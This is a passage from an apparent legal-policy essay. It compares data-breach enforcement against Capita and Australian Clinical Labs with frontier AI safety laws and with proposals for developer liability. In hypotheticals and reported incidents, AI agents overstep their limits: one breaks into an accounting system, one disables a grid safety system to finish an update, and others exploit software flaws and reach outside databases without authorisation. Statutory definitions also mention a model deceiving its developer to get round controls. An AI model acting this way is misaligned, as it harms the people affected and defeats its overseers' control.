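The mitigating factors reduced each fine by 20 per cent. They included a year of free credit monitoring for the people affected, searches for the stolen data online, cooperation with other authorities and, again, the admission. The ICO gave no credit for improving security, because it would expect any company to do this. It also gave none for reporting the breach about 14 hours after the ransomware appeared, because the law already required Capita to report without undue delay.

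Capita said this would encourage companies to report at the last moment. But the ICO can treat prompt reporting as routine only because it is compulsory. A company that discovers a bribe can usually choose whether to tell prosecutors, which is why Ultra's discount depended partly on how much it had disclosed. If a law already required AI developers to report serious incidents, there would be less need to reward them for reporting.

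The settlement reduced the fine by a final £6.3 million. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. So no tribunal will decide whether the ICO was right to rely on an internal target, or whether three analysts per shift is a fair expectation. Capita faces a separate High Court claim, which had 3,973 named claimants by April 2024.

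### Inherited systems at Australian Clinical Labs

A week before the Capita decision, the Federal Court of Australia imposed the first civil penalty under the country's Privacy Act, in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025). The Act requires an organisation holding personal information to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances" to protect it, and no court had interpreted these words before.

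Australian Clinical Labs (ACL) is one of Australia's largest private pathology companies. On 19 December 2021 it bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab, whose work included genetic tests in pregnancy and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. The purchase included Medlab's computers, which held information on more than 223,000 people. ACL planned to move the systems into its own network or shut them down by the end of June 2022.

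A criminal gang called the Quantum Group attacked Medlab about two months after ACL bought it. Medlab's server was running a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting two years earlier. Its files were unencrypted, its antivirus software could not stop some malicious programs, and its firewalls kept only an hour of records. ACL had not spotted several of these weaknesses before the purchase.

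Nobody disputed that ACL was responsible for the systems from the day it took them over. Justice Halley counted against ACL both its failure to find the weaknesses before the purchase and its delay in finding them afterwards. Because ACL admitted the breach, the court did not have to decide how long a careful buyer could take to repair the systems it had bought. A contested case might have answered this, which would have helped an AI developer that bought another company's model and discovered weaknesses in its safeguards.

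ACL also had written plans for responding to a cyberattack, but they did not clearly assign roles, and some steps relied on technology that Medlab did not use. The Medlab manager who first took charge had no training in responding to cyberattacks and received the plans only after the attack had begun.

### Relying on an outside contractor

ACL relied on a security contractor, StickmanCyber, to investigate. The gang had threatened to publish stolen data within 48 hours. On the first evening, the contractor told ACL that the threat was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost.

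The contractor spent 44.5 hours on the investigation before reporting on 2 March 2022. It had monitored 3 of at least 127 affected computers and looked at records from only one firewall. It first opened those records about four hours after the ransom note arrived, but the firewalls kept records for only an hour, so the records could hardly have shown what happened during the attack. It also had not researched whether the gang usually stole data.

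By 21 March ACL had concluded that it did not need to notify the regulator. On 25 March the government's cyber security centre passed on a report that Medlab might have been attacked and reminded ACL of the notification rules. ACL's chief information officer replied that the company did not believe any data had left its systems, and later told the board that nobody had detected any theft. The gang put 86 gigabytes of Medlab's data online, and in June the centre warned ACL that data had been published.

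The Federal Court of Australia found it unreasonable for ACL to rely solely on the contractor, because ACL knew how little the contractor had examined. ACL was in much the same position as Abarca at TSB, who knew that his supplier's tests were incomplete. A company that hires an expert therefore needs to find out what the expert checked before relying on the expert's conclusion.

ACL notified the regulator on 10 July, 24 days after it learned that the data had been published. The court accepted that ACL could have done so within two or three days, because the required statement was short. Under Australian law, the statement needs only basic facts and advice for the people affected, so a company can report before it finishes its investigation.

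### The penalty and the agreed facts

ACL agreed to pay A$5.8 million, and the court approved the division of that sum:

| Failure | Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking reasonable steps to protect the information | A$4.2 million | A$495 billion |
| Not assessing the suspected breach properly | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |
| Not notifying the regulator soon enough | A$0.8 million | A$2.2 million |

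The first maximum is so large because the court counted a separate breach of the law for each of the 223,000 people. The penalty comes to about A$19 per person. ACL paid a far larger share of the maximum for its conduct after the attack than for the weak security before it, but this comparison means little because a maximum of A$495 billion is so unrealistic.

The judge thought that several features of the case, including ACL's size and the involvement of its most senior managers, pointed to a penalty above A$5.8 million. But ACL had not acted deliberately, it had cooperated and apologised, and its board had approved a programme to improve security before it bought Medlab. The breaches also arose from a single course of conduct. OAIC, the Australian privacy regulator, notes that the maximum penalty for each later breach can be A$50 million or more.

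The parties had agreed on the penalty and a statement of facts. An Australian judge must still be satisfied that the company broke the law, but may rely on its admissions to reach that conclusion. The judge also considers whether the agreed penalty falls within an acceptable range. In this case, the judge recognised that an agreed penalty usually reflects compromise, including each side's wish to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

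This makes the decision more useful on the meaning of "reasonable steps" than on how much security was enough. Drawing on cases about financial companies, the judge said the test is objective and depends on the circumstances, such as the sensitivity of the information, the size of the organisation and any earlier attacks. An organisation cannot meet the duty just by handing it to someone else. The court considers whether the steps the organisation took were reasonable as a whole. The organisation does not have to find the best possible steps, take every reasonable step or follow "one true path".

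This standard is easier to satisfy than the duty on British employers to take *all* reasonable steps against sexual harassment. The same Australian Act uses the stricter wording for one purpose, requiring an organisation to take "all reasonable steps" to assess a suspected breach within 30 days. Parliament evidently saw a difference between preventing attacks, where an organisation must choose among many precautions, and completing one urgent task on time. A law on AI could make a similar distinction.

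ACL admitted so many failings that the court did not need to say which mattered most. For example, it did not consider whether encryption and longer retention of firewall records would have been enough without better antivirus software.

### Burden, standards and response compared

NAP was the only one of the three cases in which the organisation bore the burden of proof. The ICO made its findings against Capita on the balance of probabilities, and the Australian regulator had to satisfy a judge that ACL had broken the law.

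The difference was smaller for Capita than this suggests, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that their processing is secure. The ICO held it against the company that it had "still not shown" that the affected systems had ever had a penetration test. A legislature reluctant to reverse the burden of proof for AI developers could get some of the same effect by requiring them to record their tests and explain their decisions.

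The ICO relied much more openly on industry standards than the other decision-makers. It cited guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, Microsoft and several standards bodies, some of it years old. Capita could have read this advice before the attack, which helped to answer any complaint about hindsight. None of the standards gave an exact time for responding to an alert, so the ICO used Capita's own target and those of its competitors.

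Capita was accredited under ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for information security, but the ICO still compared its practices with the standard and found that they fell short on the points at issue. Some American laws try to specify reasonable security in advance, whereas under the GDPR, standards are evidence of what was appropriate. The Australian judge did not measure ACL against any named technical standard because the company had already admitted its failings. In the NAP ruling, standards matter mainly because courts must consider the state of the art.

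AI developers have fewer settled standards, so a court would probably rely more on a developer's own targets and on what its competitors do. Competitors' practice is a weaker guide in a field with only a handful of companies. Similar response times at sixteen security services are fairly good evidence of what is achievable, but three AI developers might all have neglected the same precaution.

The cases also differ in how they treat the response to an attack. Capita's slow response to the alert was part of its security failure, because Article 32 covers an organisation's ability to keep its systems secure over time. Australian law instead has separate duties to investigate and to notify, each with its own penalty. The NAP ruling was mainly about the measures in place before the attack.

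These differences affect how a legislature would write a reasonable-steps defence for AI. A defence that considers only the precautions in place when the harm began would ignore a developer's decision to let the harm continue for days. Separate duties to investigate and report would cover this without confusing whether the developer tried to prevent the harm with whether it acted properly once it knew.

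Two larger Australian cases could test the meaning of "reasonable steps" more thoroughly. The privacy regulator has sued the health insurer Medibank and the telecoms company Optus over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people, according to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*. Both cases were still under way in October 2025, according to *Landmark privacy penalty* (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025). If either company contests the claim to the end, a judge will have to resolve disputed evidence about what its security should have included.

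In a related dispute, Medibank tried to keep outside reports on its cyberattack confidential by claiming legal privilege, which protects documents created mainly to obtain legal advice. A judge rejected the claim, and in 2026 an appeal court found Medibank's challenge too weak to proceed, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Lawyers for litigation*. A company that commissions a report both to repair its systems and to prepare for litigation may therefore have to give it to its opponents. This would help claimants and regulators establish what went wrong, but some companies may respond by asking their investigators to write less down.

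## What frontier AI laws already require

In the cases so far, courts and regulators compared an organisation's conduct with an outside standard such as "adequate", "reasonable" or "appropriate". Lawmakers in California and New York each passed a bill with a standard of this kind for frontier developers, but neither standard took effect. The American laws that have been enacted mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The European Union relies more on an outside standard.

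### California's vetoed duty of care

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. They would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

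The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

A developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol would have done well on the second point but badly on the first. The third point resembles the ICO's comparison of Capita with 16 competing security services, though a court would have had far fewer AI developers to compare.

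The bill imposed a duty of care, not a reasonable-steps defence, because California's attorney general would have had to prove that the developer fell short. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $20 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing power. A developer that took unreasonable risks of critical harm would have violated the bill, but a careful developer could also have violated it by breaking a more specific rule, for example by missing an audit.

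Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it took too little account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on better evidence. Newsom did not specifically criticise the duty of reasonable care, so the veto is little evidence of whether that standard would have worked.

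After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the resulting law exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

### SB 53: a duty to follow one's own framework

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers need a safety framework.

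The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

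A large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must send summaries about internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

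A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for a bigger company it is a smaller share. The statute does not explain how to count violations. In the Australian Clinical Labs case, the method of counting made an enormous difference to the maximum penalty.

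Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model;
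- death or injury resulting from someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, altering them or stealing them;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The hypothetical debt-collection agent, which broke into an accounting system and caused a £2 million loss, would almost certainly fall outside this definition because it injured nobody, did not deceive its developer, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

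#### Where the word "reasonable" appears

SB 53 uses the word "reasonable" several times, but never to set the level of precaution a developer must take. The legislature states in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section makes this a duty.

The closest provision to a reasonable-steps defence concerns misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards have passed every test, relying on a supplier's letter that only predicted they would, like the one Abarca received at TSB. The developer may have been honest, but it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.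 The statute does not specify who has to prove reasonableness.

SB 53 reverses the burden of proof only for claims of retaliation against whistleblowers, not for the safety of a developer's models. If an employee who handles safety risks shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a higher standard of proof than Skansen had to meet.

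A late revision of California's bill added the exception for honest and reasonable statements. According to the California Legislature's list of amendments, the same revision cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments for internal models from public view. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

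#### Compliance without care, and care without compliance

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still take unreasonable risks. The law requires developers to define capability thresholds but does not specify where to set them. Suppose two developers find that their models can give a novice some help with a biological weapon. One developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at that point, while the other's requires them only once the model can guide a novice through the whole process. If both follow their frameworks and report accurately, both comply, even if every outside expert thinks the second threshold is reckless.

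A developer can also weaken a promise instead of keeping it. It has 30 days to publish a change, so the public might learn of the weaker rule only after the developer has released a model under it. The developer must also publish a justification, which offers some protection because it may be reluctant to explain publicly why it lowered a standard just before a launch, but the statute does not require the justification to be a good one.

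A developer can also act reasonably and still violate its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside testers will examine every new safeguard before it is used. Its engineers then discover a dangerous flaw and install a repair without waiting for the testers. Most people would call that reasonable, but it violates the framework, and the exception for reasonable statements does not apply to conduct. The attorney general might well decline to sue, or ask for a very small penalty.

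This gives developers a reason to promise less, and Capita raised the same problem about its own response target. The ICO compared that target with competitors' targets, but SB 53 doesn't require such a comparison. A developer that promises to review serious alerts within an hour risks a penalty if it takes three hours, while a competitor that promises only "timely" review probably does not. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend vague wording, or an emergency exception in each promise.

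### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The bill text from the New York State Senate would have required developers to test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and to write their safety protocols in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

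Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", much the same complaint that critics made about the bribery defence. New York responded by replacing the standard with rules that closely follow California's.

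Governor Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article entirely. It uses California's definitions of frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

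The Act is mostly stricter than California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, which leaves less room for vagueness. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules, including ones that require more disclosure. The Act gives the office no clear power to set a minimum level of safety.

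The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore could not wait until it was certain, which is what Australian Clinical Labs did. But the Act sets no deadline for investigating a suspicion, so a developer that investigated very little might not learn the facts that start the 72 hours. Australia's 30-day limit for assessing a suspected data breach addresses this problem.

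A developer could therefore still comply with the amended Act while taking unreasonable risks, as in California, although a detailed framework would make those risks easier for outsiders to spot. More detail would also give a careful developer more ways to break the framework by accident. New York also kept California's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception again does not excuse departing from the framework.

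### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Illinois is the only American jurisdiction to require an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

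The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a competent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

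An audit like this would probably have caught Ultra's missing bid forms. But it might have missed the error in Ultra's corruption index, because Algeria counted as low risk under the policy as written. The Illinois auditor likewise checks whether the developer followed its framework and met the Act's other requirements, but the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework was strict enough.

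The answer is therefore much the same as for the other two states. A developer with a lax framework can pass its audit, while a careful developer can be in breach for hiring its auditor late. The auditor may, however, treat small departures from the framework as substantial compliance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
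| Large developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

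Illinois also offers something close to a safe harbour. State officials can designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's Act on incident reporting and audits, and a developer that meets it counts as complying with the whole Act. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. In all three states, falling short of the chosen federal standard is itself a violation.

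None of the three laws protects a developer from claims under other laws. The New York and Illinois laws give injured people no right to sue for a breach, but someone harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim in any of the three states. The court could treat the developer's framework as evidence without accepting it as the standard of care.

The case for this approach is that legislators know less than developers about which precautions work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Politics also helps explain the approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. At least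 one company has already released a framework designed for all three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

AEI's argument is strong against detailed technical rules, which would soon be out of date, but weaker against a general standard of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. Hochul raises the more serious objection to such a standard, which is that developers would not know in advance what it required.

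### The European Union's outside standard

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Under Article 55, the developer must:

- evaluate the model using methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests that simulate attacks;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
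- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties do not depend on what the developer has promised. A developer with a lax framework can still be in breach if it fails to mitigate a serious risk or has inadequate security, much as Capita was under the GDPR.

The Act gives little detail, so the European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, and hold back any model that does not meet them. They must also normally bring in outside evaluators. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

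A developer can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is therefore not a safe harbour, and its status is similar to that of the Home Office's fraud guidance. A developer that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has to show that it complies by other adequate means. Formal European standards, once published, will offer stronger protection because developers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

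A developer taking unreasonable risks would find it harder to comply fully with the EU's rules than with the American ones. But the difference may be smaller in practice, because the Code lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The size of the difference depends largely on how willing the Commission is to reject criteria it considers too loose.

A careful developer can also be in breach in Europe. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and might miss the deadline because of an honest mistake in estimating its use of computing power. However, the Commission can fine a developer only if the breach was intentional or negligent, so the developer's care matters even under a simple rule. None of the three American states makes negligence a condition of its penalty.

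The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026 the Commission had held the power to fine for four months, too short for a contested case to establish what "adequate" security or mitigation means. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which would have to give reasons for their decision, as the Skansen jury did not.

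### The first year of SB 53

California has more experience, but little of it is public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin its annual reports on critical safety incidents until January 2027, and the reports will be anonymised.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials then check these disclosures. The study found that risks that had seemed hypothetical became well documented in the year after the law passed. Models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

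According to the study, California still needs to increase the number of organisations that can test models and assess developers, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Basic questions about how to apply the law also remain open, including how detailed a framework has to be. If officials accept a vague framework, the duty to follow it will require very little of developers.

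Singer and colleagues wrote mainly to help officials apply the law. They did not measure how well developers complied or whether SB 53 made any model safer. The group had close links to both government and AI developers. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). To prove a breach of this kind, the attorney general would need to show what OpenAI had committed to and that it had not done it, but not that the models were dangerous. The duty is therefore relatively easy to enforce if the commitment was clear.

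California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed and tested models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

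Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. If that claim goes to trial, a court will have to consider whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, regardless of the commitments in its framework.

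## Proposals to make AI developers liable, with and without a defence

The American state laws penalise a developer mainly for breaking its own commitments or failing to report. None of them imposes civil or criminal liability on a developer simply because its model caused a disaster. Several writers have proposed laws that would, but they disagree about whether to excuse a developer that took care, and who should have to prove that it did.

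A hypothetical disaster makes the proposals easier to compare. An electricity company uses a frontier developer's AI agent to manage software updates. The developer tested the agent for months, paid outside testers, fixed everything they found and kept staff on duty around the clock. The agent disables a safety system to finish an update, causing a three-day blackout that kills 120 people and does $3 billion of property damage. The developer's staff stop the agent within minutes, but too late to prevent the blackout, and nobody discovers why the agent did it.

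### Slabe's offence

Slabe would require a prosecutor to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use counts as deployment, so a developer could be convicted over a model it never released. The developer would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

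Slabe uses the UK fraud offence as a template, but that offence requires a person to have committed fraud. An AI system cannot commit fraud, so Slabe replaces the person's crime with the harm itself. The system's behaviour counts as the act, and whether the company was at fault depends on its precautions.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has instead suggested treating a company's AI system as its employee, so that American law would attribute the system's acts to the company. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. Prosecutors would also have to show that the system's behaviour met the elements of an existing crime, and infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct that might be hard to prove.

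Slabe's solution also has a drawback, because causing a loss, unlike fraud, is not always wrong. An AI trading system could cost its competitors $1 billion just by predicting prices better than they do. A statute based on harm would need to define harm narrowly, perhaps as death, injury and damage to property or computer systems.

In the blackout case, the developer would present its test results, its testers' reports and its staff rotas. If the jury thought it more likely than not that these precautions were reasonable, it would acquit. The victims would receive nothing from the trial and would have to bring a civil claim.

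If the jury convicted, a court could order the developer to withdraw the model, or put the developer on probation with a supervised compliance programme. A prosecutor can also bring a case when the victim has commercial reasons not to sue. Slabe points out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partnered with OpenAI instead of suing after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

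### What the offence leaves unsettled

The wording of Slabe's essay, which is not a draft statute, varies on two points that would matter in court. In one place the prosecutor must prove that the system caused the harm, and in another only that it "caused or materially contributed to" the harm. If the electricity company had ignored a warning to keep the agent away from safety systems, the developer could dispute causation more easily than material contribution. Slabe also describes the defence both as "reasonable precautions" and as "all reasonable care". The word "all" would set the stricter standard that British employers now face over sexual harassment.

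**Misuse by customers** might also fall outside the offence. Suppose a model tells a saboteur how to disable a power grid, and the saboteur then does it without further help. Slabe's defence refers to assisting and encouraging harm, which suggests that the offence should cover this case. But the offence requires that an AI system's conduct caused the harm, and a court might decide that the saboteur caused it. The statute would need to include assistance in the offence as well as in the defence.

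**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and alter, raise a similar problem. Publishing a model counts as deploying it. If another company retrains the model and removes its safeguards, it is unclear whether the original developer still "developed" the system that did the harm. A company that only runs someone else's model would not commit the offence, even if it had switched off the safeguards, because it did not develop the model.

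The presumption of innocence is the most serious legal objection, because a jury could convict a company while thinking it just as likely as not that the company took proper care. Slabe relies partly on *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a warehouse. That case supports convicting someone for failing to prevent a violation, but not reversing the burden of proof. The Court said that a defendant who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of it, and the government must then still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

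Other cases support Slabe more. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a defence that would reduce the crime to manslaughter. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal upheld a reversed burden of proof in workplace-safety law, partly because the defendant was well placed to know what precautions were possible. A cautious legislature could still choose the rule in *Park*, under which a developer would have to produce evidence of its precautions but would no longer lose when the evidence was evenly balanced.

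### Strict liability

In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts already apply strict liability to such activities, and Weil wants them to apply it to AI developers too. He expects developers to find better precautions if they have to pay whenever the existing ones fail.

Weil's best argument is that a negligence court is unlikely to ask whether releasing an AI model was worth the risk. After a road accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger it posed to others. A developer could therefore run all the standard tests, know that its safeguards would probably fail, release the model anyway and owe nothing. Following best practice may not make a model safe enough when nobody has solved the underlying technical problem.

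This is also a problem for a reasonable-steps defence. A court could address it by deciding that delaying the release was the only reasonable precaution, but judges and jurors might be reluctant to do so unless the statute required them to consider delay.

Under Weil's rule, the developer would pay for the blackout. It might also owe punitive damages, which Weil would add when a smaller disaster shows that a model could have caused one too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose the larger disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer can pay at most $10 billion, and 100 such near misses occur for every disaster of that size. Charging $10 billion for each near miss would cover the whole risk. If only 10 near misses occurred, each charge would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts this limit and says lawmakers may need to require approval before release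 if near misses are rare.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensatory damages.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the campaign group published in July 2026 for state legislatures, would write strict liability into statute for the largest disasters. It would apply when a frontier model causes any of the following:

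- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths, injuries and damage can add up over twelve months, so many small accidents could together reach a threshold. The blackout meets three of the four tests. The developer would pay and could not shift the cost to the electricity company by contract. The Act would not apply to the electricity company, but victims could still sue it under other laws.

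The Act's thresholds are abrupt. If an agent destroyed $900 million of business records and did no other damage, its developer would owe nothing under the Act, but if the loss were $1.1 billion, the developer would be liable for the full amount. For open-weight models, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. This rule is clearer than Slabe's proposal, but a developer that cannot recall its model would bear the risk for the whole five years.

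A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such thresholds. It would treat a frontier model as a product, and a court would consider the developer's testing, security and controls when deciding whether the model was defective. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence. The court would also consider whether operators could intervene in time, given how fast the model acts. This factor could count against the careful developer, whose staff needed minutes to stop an agent that had already brought down the grid. If the court found the model defective, the electricity company could be jointly liable with the developer.

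Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), emphasises that strict liability can deter developers from releasing models that would benefit society overall, because developers do not capture all the benefits. Suppose a model for finding software flaws would be worth $5 billion to society, earn its developer $1 billion and cause $2 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $3 billion from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and keep the model off the market. In reply to a simpler version of this objection, Weil argues that customers could pay higher prices. But the developer can charge only those who buy the model, and many people who benefit from safer software would never buy it.

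### Protection in return for certification

Dean Ball starts from the opposite concern, that developers need a reason to accept oversight voluntarily. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims (civil claims for harm) arising from customers' misuse of their models.

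Several bodies could compete, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Because the bodies would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time, they could also keep up with models that change every week. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might breach competition law if they exchanged it directly.

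This resembles a narrow safe harbour. A certificate would not protect the developer of the agent that caused the blackout, because nobody misused the agent. The victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but would probably lose because the developer was careful.

If a saboteur had tricked the agent into disabling the grid, the certificate could protect the developer even if the victims proved that the developer had been careless about that particular trick. Ball's plan therefore depends on certifiers setting high standards, but they have an incentive to attract developers by asking for less. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would still have to be willing to withdraw a lenient body's authority.

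### Negligence with easier proof

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, defends negligence liability because it is flexible enough to cover a stolen model, an internal experiment that goes wrong or a careless open-weight release. Product liability may not apply in such cases if nobody sold anything. But Ramakrishnan would change the law in two ways.

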